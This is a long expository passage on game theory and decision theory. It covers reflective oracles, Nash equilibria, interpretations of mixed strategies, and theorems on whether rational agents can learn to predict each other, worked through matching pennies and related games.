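In matching pennies, a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and action 1 is heads. The matcher plays heads with probability m, and the mismatcher plays heads with probability w. The matcher's expected utility is w for heads and 1 − w for tails, so its program E returns 1 with probability w. The matcher in effect asks whether the mismatcher plays heads more than half the time. The mismatcher's program returns 1 with probability 1 − m, so the mismatcher in effect asks whether the matcher plays tails more than half the time.

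If w were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always send the matcher to heads and therefore always send the mismatcher to tails, which would make w equal to 0. A value of w below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, and so does any value of m except 1/2. Both questions are therefore exactly at the threshold, and the oracle must answer each with a fair coin flip. Each agent's action is the oracle's answer, so the agents' randomness comes from the oracle.

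The oracle's answers create the exact tie, so it doesn't depend on these particular payoffs. Suppose the matcher gets 2 instead of 1 for matching on heads. The matcher is then indifferent when 2w = 1 − w, or w = 1/3, so the oracle has to make the mismatcher play heads one third of the time. Each player's odds are those that make the other indifferent, as in the game between Holmes and Moriarty.

A simpler agent might always play heads when heads and tails have equal expected utility. Matching pennies has no consistent prediction under that rule, and Wyeth and colleagues explain why their agents can't follow it just by calculating expected utilities. An agent with a reflective oracle can estimate the expected utility of each action to any precision. If one action is better, a precise enough estimate will show it. If the two are exactly equal, the agent could refine its estimates forever, because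 no finite precision rules out a tiny difference. A single query to the oracle settles the choice in either case.

Leike and colleagues note that deterministic optimal strategies always exist, but that agents with the oracle typically can't compute them. This seems the best reason to say that such agents *must* randomize, since an agent that can't recognize a tie can't follow a fixed rule for breaking it.

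### From oracles to Nash equilibria and back

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when several agents all choose their actions this way, their action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its two conditions on the questions the agents ask. The conditions make the oracle name the better action whenever there is one. An agent therefore takes an action with positive probability only if no other action has a higher expected utility, so its strategy is a best response. The agents don't need to look for an equilibrium or even know that they are in a game, because each treats the others as part of its environment.

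The converse also holds for any equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are fractions. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that if the oracle's answers to the players' questions are fixed at the equilibrium probabilities, its answers to all other questions can be chosen so that the whole oracle is reflective. Each of the three equilibria in the drivers' game therefore has a matching oracle, and the oracle the drivers have determines which equilibrium they play.

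Two agents with identical code and roles ask the oracle the same question, so it gives both the same odds. The two robots at the narrow door therefore play their symmetric equilibrium.

Games can also be used to build oracles. Fallenstein and colleagues start with a finite list of n questions about programs, where each program makes at most B oracle calls and asks only questions on the list. They turn this list into a game with n(2B + 1) players, so ten questions with up to three calls each need 70 players. The mixed strategies of n main players give the oracle's answer probabilities for the n questions. Other players act as copies of the main players to represent repeated calls. Each copy plays a variant of matching pennies that forces its probabilities to equal the original's. Any method of finding Nash equilibria will then find suitable answer probabilities.

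### Why a complete oracle exists

A complete oracle has to answer infinitely many questions at once. The proof that one exists has the same structure as Nash's. Fallenstein and colleagues consider tables that list the probability that the oracle answers 1 for each program and threshold, and the probability that each program returns 1. All entries lie between 0 and 1, so the set of possible tables is convex. It is also compact, even though each table is infinitely long.

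The next step is a map that assigns to each table a set of revised tables:

- **Oracle entries.** The revised entry for M and p is 1 if the old table gives M a probability above p, and 0 if it gives M a probability below p. If the two are equal, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed.
- **Program entries.** These follow from one step of computation. If the program halts with 0 or 1, its entry is that output. If it tosses a coin, its entry is the average of the entries for the two states it could reach, weighted by the coin's odds. If it calls the oracle, the weights are the oracle's odds in the old table. After any other step, its entry is the old entry for its new state.

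Every table has at least one allowed revision, and the average of two allowed revisions is also allowed. The map's graph is closed because an oracle entry jumps between 0 and 1 only at the threshold, where every value in between is also allowed. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which Glicksberg and Ky Fan both published in 1952, then guarantees a table that is one of its own revisions. The oracle's answers in this table fit how the programs behave when given those answers, so the oracle is reflective.

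If the oracle had to give a definite answer at the threshold, the set of allowed values there wouldn't be convex, and the theorem would no longer apply.

### Answers that settle at an unknown time

The existence proof doesn't show how to construct an oracle. Leike and colleagues found a way to do so, in a weak sense, by proving that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce guesses that converge to it. We can stop the program at any time and get a provisional answer, which will be close if the program has run long enough, but we can't tell how long is enough. By contrast, a program can compute a number such as π to ten correct digits and stop when it has them.

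The method searches through partial tables. At stage k, it uses only the first k questions on a fixed list, allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and runs each program for at most k steps. It rejects any table that these short runs contradict. It then tries to extend a surviving table to stage k + 1, where it may adjust the earlier answers slightly. If no extension survives, it goes back and tries a different table.

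Each stage has only finitely many tables, and some path through the stages never fails, because a reflective oracle exists. The search therefore backtracks to each stage only finitely often, and its answers converge. But the last backtrack to a stage can come arbitrarily late, since a program that has run for a billion steps without returning an answer may still return one on the next step. The search must also handle a huge number of possible tables. Stage 10 has more than 10³⁰, because each of its ten questions has 1,025 possible answers.

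A cleverer method couldn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose an ordinary program could calculate the odds of any of the oracle's answers to within 1/3. Another program could then calculate the odds for the question about itself, without calling the oracle, and do the opposite of the likelier answer. Because this program uses no randomness, it would always return the same value, either 0 or 1, and the oracle would have to answer the question about it correctly every time. An estimate within 1/3 is accurate enough to identify that answer, so the program would do the opposite of what the oracle correctly predicts, which is impossible.

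This limit arises because one device must answer questions about every program. For a single finite game, an ordinary algorithm can find or closely approximate the equilibrium odds, and a random number generator can then pick actions with those odds. Leike and colleagues call their solution for the general case "purely theoretical", although they think practical methods could be derived from it. An agent that stopped the search early would act on answers that might still be completely wrong.

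### Agents that predict themselves

The agents described so far predict everything except their own choice. They evaluate an action by predicting what would happen if they took it while everything else, including the other agents' behaviour, stayed the same. This is causal decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole "universe", which includes the agent itself. The agent evaluates an action by predicting what it would observe if it learned that it had taken that action, which is a form of evidential decision theory.

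The two theories disagree about the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an AI agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so causal decision theory recommends defecting, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

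An evidential agent counts its own choice as evidence about the copy's. If it thinks the copy will match its choice with probability q, whatever it chooses, it expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating is better when q is greater than 5/7 (about 71%). For an exact copy, q is close to 1.

Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response given its own beliefs about the universe, including how similar the other agents are to it. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents take their true similarities into account. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium.

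The agents have a reason to expect others to resemble them somewhat, even before they meet anyone. Their prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs.

An agent that predicts its own actions also needs to be uncertain about them. If it is certain it will cooperate, it can't work out what it would observe after defecting, because probabilities conditional on an impossible event are undefined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability in every situation, a condition they call a "grain of uncertainty". The model can meet this condition by including one hypothesis in which everything happens at random. Only the agent's beliefs need to be hedged, so it can still choose its best action every time.

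Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an alternative to the reflective oracle exists. This alternative, the reflective universal inductor, is a predictor whose hypotheses include universes where agents use the same predictor. It gives agents another way to predict each other consistently, but it doesn't determine how they should act on their predictions. The twins can predict each other perfectly under either decision theory, and neither theory produces a tie that would call for a coin toss. The theories differ on whether an agent should cooperate because its choice is evidence that its twin will cooperate, even though it doesn't cause the twin to do so.

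### Learning part of a pattern

An opponent may be predictable in some respects and erratic in others. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle can learn the predictable part of such an opponent's behavior. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of predicting a sequence of bits. It combines the forecasts of all hypotheses in a very broad class, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions.

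The ordinary version can fail on a simple pattern. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. Kusum cites a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits. On the resulting sequence, the predictor never learns to reliably assign high probability to the correct even bits, even though the rule always holds.

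Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle does learn the rule, whatever the odd bits are. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd bits. For an ordinary Solomonoff predictor, such a hypothesis may fall outside the predictor's class. With a reflective oracle, it is inside the class, and the predictor's total loss can exceed that of any hypothesis in the class by at most a fixed amount. The two make the same forecasts on odd bits, so the whole difference in their losses comes from the even bits. Because this difference is bounded, the probability the predictor gives the correct even bit must approach 1.

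The theorem also covers rules that only set limits, such as "the chance of a 1 is between 0.6 and 0.8". For any sequence source that obeys the rule, add up the squared distances by which the forecasts fall outside the limits. The expected total is at most

(K + C) × ln 2 / 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the limits, and C is a constant. If K + C were 100, the total would be at most about 35, and the expected number of forecasts that miss the limits by more than 0.1 would be below 3,500, however long the sequence. Kusum also proves that the forecasts are calibrated on every sequence.

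These results are about one predictor and a sequence of bits, not players in a game. They are still relevant to mutual prediction because the source of the sequence may read the forecasts and counter them. An opponent can stay unpredictable on some moves this way, but it can't hide a computable rule that it follows on the others.

### Sharing one oracle

The main objection to this view is that all the agents have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. Suppose one of the two drivers has an oracle that corresponds to the equilibrium where both keep left, and the other has one that corresponds to the equilibrium where both keep right. Each oracle is reflective, but its predictions are about a world in which everyone uses that oracle. The drivers therefore block each other, and both predictions are false.

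The objection is weaker in matching pennies. The game has only one equilibrium, so every reflective oracle gives its players the same odds, and two players with different oracles would still predict each other correctly. In any finite two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. Players with different oracles will therefore still end up in an equilibrium, even if the game has several. A shared oracle matters most where agents need to coordinate, which often doesn't require randomness, and least in the purely competitive games that make the best case for randomizing.

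Wyeth and colleagues suggest several situations in which agents might share an oracle. The most convincing is a single agent that predicts itself, since it would naturally use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. The environment doesn't need to contain an oracle, as long as programs with access to the oracle can describe the environment's behaviour. More speculatively, they mention members of a common culture and the parts of a single mind. They also observe that people have roughly similar computing power and must stop reasoning about each other at some point. They suggest a reflective oracle as one possible model of how this reasoning ends.

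Copies of one AI model may be another candidate, because they would make the same estimates from the same information. But nothing guarantees that a trained model's estimates meet the oracle's two conditions. Kusum constructs a predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the oracle's class. This suggests that agents might be able to replace the oracle with a forecaster, though they would still have to share it.

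Agents that share the oracle's odds still need independent random draws. Fallenstein and colleagues ensure this by making every call to the oracle independent, but real software needs a source of private randomness for each agent. If the two robots at the door used the same random number generator with the same starting value, they would both go or both wait every time, and neither would ever get through alone.

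## The view that only beliefs need to be uncertain

Some game theorists think agents don't need to randomize. In their view, an agent picks an action, and "50/50" describes other agents' beliefs about which action it will pick.

Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, gives a reason to doubt that a rational agent ever has to toss a coin. His example is a traveller choosing between a flight with a tight connection and a slower trip with a long layover. Under standard decision theory, the traveller may toss a coin if the two trips have exactly the same expected utility, but may also just book either one, so tossing a coin is sometimes permissible but never required.

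### Equilibrium between beliefs

If nobody randomizes, a mixed equilibrium has to be a fact about beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger work out what two players must know for their beliefs to form one. They call a player's prediction of the others a conjecture, and they count a player as knowing something if the player gives it probability 1. Their theorem for two players has three conditions:

1. Each player knows both players' payoffs.
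2. Each player knows that both are rational, meaning that they maximize expected payoff given their beliefs.
3. Each player knows the other's conjecture.

The two conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof considers two players, Rowena and Colin, and any action of Rowena's that Colin thinks possible. Colin knows her payoffs, her conjecture about what he will do, and that she is rational. Her action must therefore be a best response to her conjecture, or he would be giving positive probability to something he knows she won't do. By the same argument, every action of Colin's that Rowena thinks possible is a best response to his conjecture. So each conjecture contains only best responses to the other, and because a mixture of best responses is itself a best response, the conjectures are best responses to each other.

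In matching pennies, each player's conjecture about the other's move must be 50/50, because a player who thought one move more likely would have a single best reply, which the other could predict. With 50/50 conjectures, neither player can work out what the other will do. If both have already chosen heads, the matcher wins, even though the mismatcher reasoned correctly and had the right odds.

Game theorists had often tied equilibrium to common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann wrote in 1987 that common knowledge underlies all of game theory. But the two-player theorem requires only one layer of knowledge, and he and Brandenburger withdraw the earlier claim. They also note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident.

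### Three or more players

If a third player, Matt, joins the game, he and Rowena may disagree about what Colin will do, and then no single probability distribution can serve as Colin's strategy. Matt may also think that Rowena's and Colin's choices are correlated, whereas in a Nash equilibrium they are independent.

Aumann and Brandenburger give an example in which Rowena and Colin play matching pennies and Matt chooses whether, in effect, to bet that their coins match. If he bets, he gets 3 when they match and 0 when they don't. If he declines, he gets 2. In the only equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt declines. If he instead thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4, the bet is worth 2.25 to him and he rationally accepts. He can think this while still giving each coin, taken alone, an even chance of heads, so he agrees with Rowena and Colin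 about both coins. Yet the beliefs that each coin is equally likely to be heads or tails and that Matt bets don't form an equilibrium.

For three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger therefore add two conditions. The players must have a common prior, meaning that their opinions differ only because their information differs. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge.

Without a common prior, everyone can know that Matt expects the coins to be correlated and that Rowena and Colin don't, and none of them has to change their mind.

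A common prior isn't enough if the players merely know each other's conjectures. In another version of the example, Rowena and Colin are in one of three boxes, with odds of 9 to 3 to 1, and only they know which. Matt might learn that they are either in the first box with matching coins or in the second with differing coins. The first box is three times as likely, so he assigns probability 3/4 to a match. When Rowena and Colin are in the second box, every signal Matt could have received leads him to 3/4, so they know his conjecture, and he knows theirs. He still accepts the bet. With more boxes, there are more layers of "everyone knows that everyone knows", but the problem remains.

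If the players' conjectures are common knowledge, each player's conjecture must be the same whichever action that player takes. Under a common prior, a player's action then carries no information about what the others do. The choices are therefore independent, and everyone has the same beliefs about each player.

These are strong requirements, and independence seems especially doubtful for agents built from one base model. Someone in Matt's position would have good reason to expect the agents' choices to be correlated.

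### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Aumann and Brandenburger use types to describe what players believe about each other's beliefs. A player's type specifies the player's action, payoffs and probabilities for the other players' types. Since those types also specify probabilities, each type implies an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, explain why an agent needs a joint belief about another agent's actions and expectations, rather than a separate belief about each. Suppose one driver on the narrow road thinks the other is equally likely to keep left or right, and also equally likely to expect her to keep left or right. These two beliefs don't settle whether she thinks he is rational. She may think that he keeps to whichever side he expects her to take, or that he always does the opposite and causes a jam.

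In 2006 Brandenburger and the logician H. Jerome Keisler found a limit to such descriptions. Their example is the sentence "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong", where Bob's assumption is the strongest thing he believes. Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong?

- If she does, then what she takes Bob to assume about her is true. She can tell that it is true, so she doesn't believe that it is wrong.
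- If she doesn't, then what she takes Bob to assume about her is false. She can tell that too, so she does believe that it is wrong.

So no type of Ann can have this belief. Brandenburger and Keisler concluded that no model of two players can include a type for every belief that ordinary logic can express about the model's own types.

The models that Dekel and Siniscalchi describe avoid the paradox by limiting what counts as a belief. Beliefs must be probability distributions, the set of types must be compact, and a type's beliefs must vary continuously with the type. Complete models then exist, in which every such belief about the other player's actions and types belongs to some type. The limits help because the probability distributions over a compact set of types needn't outnumber the types, whereas any set has more subsets than members, so there can't be a separate type for every set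 of types. These models are enough for the belief view in finite games like matching pennies.

### Private reasons in place of coins

Aumann and Brandenburger leave open why an agent takes the action it does. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed an answer in 1973. At a Nobel seminar recorded in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), he explained that he was motivated by the potential instability of mixed equilibria, in which each player has infinitely many other strategies that are just as good. Harsanyi showed that the ties between strategies disappear if players' payoffs are slightly uncertain.

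Suppose each player of matching pennies gets a small bonus for playing heads, which only that player can see. The bonus is equally likely to be any number from −ε to ε, and a negative bonus is a fine. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the matcher's bonus is 0.03. If the matcher expects the mismatcher to play heads half the time, heads is worth 0.03 on average, tails is worth 0, and tossing a coin to choose between them is worth 0.015. The matcher therefore strictly prefers heads and plays it.

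Each player chooses heads exactly when its bonus is positive, without randomizing. The bonus is positive half the time, so anyone who can't see it should predict 50/50. This holds for any ε above zero because the game itself gives the players no reason to prefer heads or tails.

Private bonuses can also produce uneven odds. Give Holmes and Moriarty each a private bonus for going to Dover, equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10 points. In equilibrium, Holmes goes to Dover 40.9% of the time. Before his bonus, Moriarty therefore expects 40.9 points from Dover and 38.7 from Canterbury, so he goes to Dover unless his bonus is below about −2.1. That makes him go there 60.7% of the time. At those odds, Dover costs Holmes 1.8 points more than Canterbury, so he goes there only if his bonus is more than 1.8, which happens 40.9% of the time. Smaller bonuses bring the odds closer to the original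 equilibrium:

| Largest possible bonus | Moriarty goes to Dover | Holmes goes to Dover |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.1% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 60.7% | 40.9% |
| 1 | 60.1% | 40.1% |
| none (Nash equilibrium) | 60% | 40% |

Harsanyi proved that almost every mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria like these, in which players use pure strategies and have independent private bonuses that shrink to zero. (Dean Foster and Peyton Young later used randomly perturbed payoffs to argue that rational players can fail to learn to predict each other.)

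A player can use private information in place of a coin flip, even if the information has nothing to do with payoffs. For example, a player could choose heads whenever the last digit of a private thermometer reading is even. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) proves that, under fairly weak conditions on what players know, a player can replace any mixed strategy with some pure one and barely change anyone's expected payoff, whatever the others do.

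### Shares of a population

Nash gave another account of mixed strategies that doesn't require players to randomize. It appears in his 1950 doctoral thesis, in a passage he never published elsewhere but which Kuhn and colleagues quote. Nash imagined a large population for each position in the game, with one member of each population repeatedly picked at random to play. The players needn't understand the game or reason about each other. They learn from experience how well each action does and use the ones that do best. If the share of each population using each action is stable, those shares form a Nash equilibrium.

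In matching pennies, there might be a thousand matchers and a thousand mismatchers, with half of each group always playing heads and the other half always playing tails. Anyone who knows a player's habit can predict that player's move, but the right prediction about an opponent picked at random is a 50% chance of heads.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, object that this account must also specify the forces that rule out other steady states. At the Nobel seminar, the economist Jörgen Weibull showed that if players tend to switch to actions that do better than average, including actions nobody is using, the population can only come to rest at a Nash equilibrium. If players only imitate each other, it can also come to rest elsewhere. Suppose every matcher plays heads and every mismatcher plays tails. The matchers lose every game, but none of them plays tails, so they have no more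 successful matcher to copy. This state lasts only until a few matchers try tails, start winning and attract imitators.

Nash's account works for anonymous opponents. It is less useful for an agent that keeps meeting the same opponent, because that opponent can learn the agent's habits.

### What fixes the proportions

If Moriarty is indifferent between Dover and Canterbury, it is unclear why he should go to Dover 60% of the time instead of 50% or 90%. Letting him decide by flipping a biased coin makes this harder to explain, because he is then also indifferent among coins of every possible bias.

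Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that an equilibrium strategy should include both a player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal. By this standard, Moriarty's strategy "go to Dover with probability 60%" is incomplete, because that probability makes Holmes indifferent and Moriarty gains nothing by doing so.

The belief view has a good answer for a single game. The 60% is Holmes's belief about Moriarty, and by the two-player theorem it can't be anything else. Moriarty needs no reason to act in that proportion, because he acts only once. But as Osborne and Rubinstein point out, the theory then predicts very little about behaviour, only that each player will choose some best response to the equilibrium beliefs. In matching pennies, both faces are best responses, so any outcome fits the prediction.

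This matters more if the game repeats. A matcher who always plays heads is making a best response to 50/50 beliefs, but a mismatcher who watches for long enough will stop expecting 50/50 play. For that expectation to last, something must keep the matcher's actions close to 50/50, and private bonuses are the best candidate. Osborne and Rubinstein raise three objections to such explanations.

Critics find it hard to accept that deliberate choices depend on irrelevant factors, since people usually have reasons for what they do. This objection is fair against the thermometer rule but has less force against Harsanyi's bonuses, which slightly affect payoffs, because even a tiny reason is enough to decide a choice when there is no other.

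They also think the resulting behaviour is fragile. If a manager's decisions depend on what he eats for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could change how often he takes each action, making other people's beliefs about him wrong. But in Harsanyi's model the players would adjust. Suppose the mismatcher's bonus stays between −0.05 and 0.05, but the matcher's shifts to between −0.02 and 0.08, so that it is positive 80% of the time. If the matcher still played heads on every positive bonus, the mismatcher would always play tails. In the new equilibrium, the matcher plays heads only when its bonus is above about 0.03, which happens 50.02% of the time, and the mismatcher plays heads 49.3% of the time, so the proportions barely change. But this reply works only once both players know about the change, and their predictions are wrong until then.

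Osborne and Rubinstein's remaining objection is that anyone who applies this idea to a real case, such as firms setting prices, should identify the private factors and show that they vary enough to produce the predicted odds. They add that people who use mixed equilibria rarely do this. That seems right, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't answer the objection, because it shows what private factors could do but not that a particular agent has them.

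### An opponent that can see inside

Private bonuses keep a player's move unpredictable only if the opponent can't see them. A mismatcher who can see the matcher's bonus knows the matcher's move and wins every time. An opponent with a copy of a deterministic agent and all its inputs also knows the agent's move and wins every time. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem is still true, but its conditions can't hold in matching pennies against such an opponent, because they would require the opponent to assign 50/50 odds to a move it already knows.

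Two exact copies with the same inputs have this problem even if neither inspects the other. If a robot at the narrow door knows that its twin will make the same choice it does, it can't honestly believe that the twin is equally likely to go or wait.

A defender of the belief view can reply that copying an agent's code does not copy its situation. Suppose the matcher's bonus depends on a sensor reading that arrives after the mismatcher has copied its program. The mismatcher then learns only the rule "heads if the bonus is positive", and 50/50 is again the right prediction. This reply is sound, but it brings the belief view very close to the view that agents must randomize, because the sensor reading serves as private randomness. An agent with a physical coin can toss it at the last moment, so inspecting the agent earlier cannot reveal the move. A random seed stored in advance is more like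 the bonus, because a mismatcher that learns it can predict the move.

Even a small chance that an opponent will discover its strategy can give an agent a reason to randomize. In *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Reny and Robson (2004) study players who each assign some probability to the opponent finding out their mixed strategy. The opponent would learn the probability of each action but not which action the player will take.

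Suppose the matcher thinks there is a 1% chance of this, and otherwise expects the mismatcher to play 50/50. If the matcher always plays heads, it loses 1 when found out, for an expected loss of 0.01. If it plays heads 60% of the time, a mismatcher who knows this plays tails and wins 0.2 on average, so the matcher's expected loss is 0.002. If it plays 50/50, its expected loss is zero. The matcher is therefore no longer indifferent, and 50/50 is its only best strategy. This also answers the question about proportions, since the matcher now has a reason to choose exactly these odds. Zollman's traveller had no such reason because the chance of a flight delay doesn't depend on how the traveller chooses.

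Reny and Robson prove that, in nearly all two-player games, equilibria of this kind approximate the ordinary mixed ones, and almost every player in them strictly prefers its own strategy. They interpret a mixed strategy as partly deliberate randomization and partly the opponent's uncertainty about which randomization the player will use. When best responses cycle, as in matching pennies, a mixed strategy always includes some deliberate randomization.

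Osborne and Rubinstein's example of tax audits suggests that the belief view seems too weak for an agent that others can inspect. A tax authority audits people at random, wants taxpayers to know its policy, and isn't indifferent between audit rates. Hedged beliefs are enough when the agent's reasons are sure to stay secret, but if others might discover those reasons, the agent does better in a game like matching pennies by choosing at random.

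### Where correct beliefs come from

The two-player theorem also assumes that each player knows what the other expects. For example, a car buyer might know the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so know what he expects of her. Aumann and Brandenburger, who give this example, say they don't want to make too much of it, but it shows that the players' shared knowledge may come from records of past behaviour rather than from reasoning about the game.

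Dekel and Siniscalchi also assume that players choose definite actions and that only beliefs are mixed, but they don't think this adequately justifies equilibrium. The assumptions about what players know are often very strong, and Dekel and Siniscalchi think these assumptions mostly spell out the textbook idea of "rationality plus correct beliefs". They conclude that equilibrium "cannot arise out of strategic reasoning alone", and suggest that a theory of learning may explain more convincingly how players come to predict each other correctly.

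## The view that rational agents cannot learn to predict each other

Every finite game has consistent predictions, but agents that start with other predictions still have to find them. Economists have mostly studied this problem in repeated games, where players observe each other's actions and revise their predictions. One theorem gives conditions under which such players learn to predict each other. Other theorems show that in games like matching pennies, players who reason perfectly may never learn to do so.

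### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved the main positive result. Their players know their own payoffs but not each other's strategies. Each player starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies the others might follow in the whole repeated game. The player updates this prior by Bayes' rule after every round and chooses a strategy with the highest expected payoff, giving later rounds less weight than earlier ones. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. If every player's prior contains a grain of truth, the players learn to predict each other, and their play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

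Here, learning to predict an opponent means learning the probabilities of its actions. If the opponent tosses a fair coin every round, a good forecaster learns to assign heads a probability close to one half, but still cannot tell how any particular toss will land.

The grain can be very small. Suppose a player of matching pennies gives the opponent's true strategy a prior probability of one in a thousand. By a bound like the one Kusum used for sequences of bits, the expected total of the squared forecasting errors over the infinite game is at most ln(1000)/2, or about 3.5. So the player can expect fewer than 350 rounds in which its forecast is off from the true probability by more than 0.1. A prior probability of one in a million only doubles this bound.

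The survey article *Belief Learning* cautions that the players approach an equilibrium of the repeated game, which need not be an equilibrium of a single round. When players are patient, the repeated game can have a great many equilibria. The survey also notes that players learn only about situations that come up. For example, two players might cooperate forever because each wrongly believes the other would punish a defection, and neither would ever discover the mistake.

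Wyeth and colleagues retell an example from Kalai and Lehrer in which the condition holds. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player expects the other to cooperate until some round, or until someone else defects, and then to defect forever. A player who is fairly sure that the other will start defecting in round 50 may do best by starting in round 49. That is a strategy of the same form, so each player's best strategy is one the other already considers possible. But this set of strategies suits only one game, and for two decades nobody found a rich set with the same property.

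### Two players who take each other for coins

Matching pennies shows why such sets are hard to find. Suppose each player believes that the other tosses the same biased coin every round, and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. After t rounds with h heads, Bayes' rule gives a forecast of (h + 1)/(t + 2) for heads. Against a real coin, this forecast would approach the true bias.

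If two such players meet, the mismatcher might play heads six times in the first ten rounds and the matcher four times. The matcher then puts the chance that the mismatcher plays heads next at 7/12, or 58%, and so is certain to play heads. The mismatcher puts the matcher's chance of heads at 5/12, or 42%, and since it thinks tails is more likely, it is also certain to play heads. Both players therefore expect a mixture of heads and tails from an opponent who is certain to play heads.

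More rounds don't help. Economists call this way of learning fictitious play. In matching pennies, each player's share of heads approaches one half, and so do the forecasts. But a player whose forecast isn't exactly 50% chooses one side with certainty, so the other player's forecast of about 50% is off by about 50 percentage points. Anyone who knew how both players learn could predict nearly every move.

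The prior contains no grain of truth because a player who responds to past play doesn't behave like a coin with a fixed bias. Each player is in effect certain that its opponent is simpler than itself. A richer prior may have the same problem. If each player believes that the other remembers at most the last k rounds, the best reply requires a memory of more than k rounds, which the other player's prior excludes.

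### Nachbar's impossibility result

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, argued that this obstacle is general, and Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result to players who only approximately maximize their payoffs and may randomize. Take the set of strategies that each player considers possible for the other. Wyeth and colleagues restate the theorem as a conflict between four conditions on these sets:

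1. **Learnability.** If both players use strategies from the sets, each learns to predict the other.
2. **Caution and symmetry.** If a strategy is in a set, so are simple variants of it, such as the same rule with heads and tails swapped. A rule that one player might use is also available to the other.
3. **Purity.** For every strategy that randomizes, the set contains a deterministic one that only ever picks actions to which the randomizing strategy gives at least some minimum probability, say 1%. The minimum is the same for the whole set.
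4. **Consistency.** Each player's set contains a best response, or nearly one, to that player's own beliefs.

In a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy all four. The proof is easiest to follow in matching pennies. Suppose the matcher considers a deterministic strategy S from its set. By caution and symmetry, the mismatcher's set contains a strategy that predicts S's move and plays the opposite face. Nachbar calls this the "evil twin" of S. The matcher considers the twin possible, so by learnability, a matcher playing S against the twin would come to predict the twin's moves. It would then know that S would lose every round, while tossing a coin would average 0. A best response has to remain best in every situation the player thinks it could reach, so S is not a best response.

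A randomizing strategy cannot be a best response either. If it were, every action it might take would have to be a best action at that point. Purity guarantees that some deterministic strategy takes only those actions. That strategy would then also be a best response, which the evil twin rules out.

Nachbar (2005), the published version of the theorem, concludes that if the sets are rich and learnable, neither player anticipates any of the other's best responses. Many natural sets meet the conditions of caution, symmetry and purity. Nachbar's examples include all strategies with a given length of memory and all strategies that a Turing machine can carry out, with or without a source of random numbers.

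The theorem covers more than conflict. It holds, however patient the players are, whenever each player would get less from its best definite action, if the opponent picked the most damaging reply, than it could secure by randomizing. In matching pennies these amounts are −1 and 0. For the two drivers on the narrow road they are 0 and 0.5, so the theorem applies to the drivers as well, even though they have two consistent predictions that are certain. (The prisoner's dilemma escapes, because defecting is best in each round whatever the other player does.)

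The conclusion that drivers cannot learn which side to keep to seems odd, and it arises because the learnability condition is too strong. The condition requires each driver to be able to learn every strategy in the set, including always steering into the other driver's path. Norman (2022) showed that players need to learn only optimal play to converge to an equilibrium, and that this weaker condition is compatible with consistency in many of Nachbar's games, including coordination games.

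Norman's exceptions to the impossibility do not include matching pennies. In his test, the opponent makes its own best reply instead of the most damaging one. A driver who keeps left then gets 1, which is more than 0.5, because the other driver keeps left too. The matcher in matching pennies still gets −1. Moriarty also fails the test. If Holmes best-responds to a definite choice, Moriarty gets at most 0, but he can average 40 by randomizing. The impossibility remains when neither player passes, as in matching pennies and the Holmes–Moriarty game.

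### Ice cream and milkshakes

Nachbar's theorem assumes restrictions on players' beliefs. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young don't restrict players' priors or learning methods, or even require players to be Bayesian. They assume only that players maximize their payoffs, base their forecasts on observed actions, and don't know each other's exact payoffs.

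Their example is matching pennies with snacks for prizes. Two people, A and B, play once a day:

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays heads** | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| **A plays tails** | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milkshake |

Their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each snack or minds paying for it. For now, we assume they care only about today's prize.

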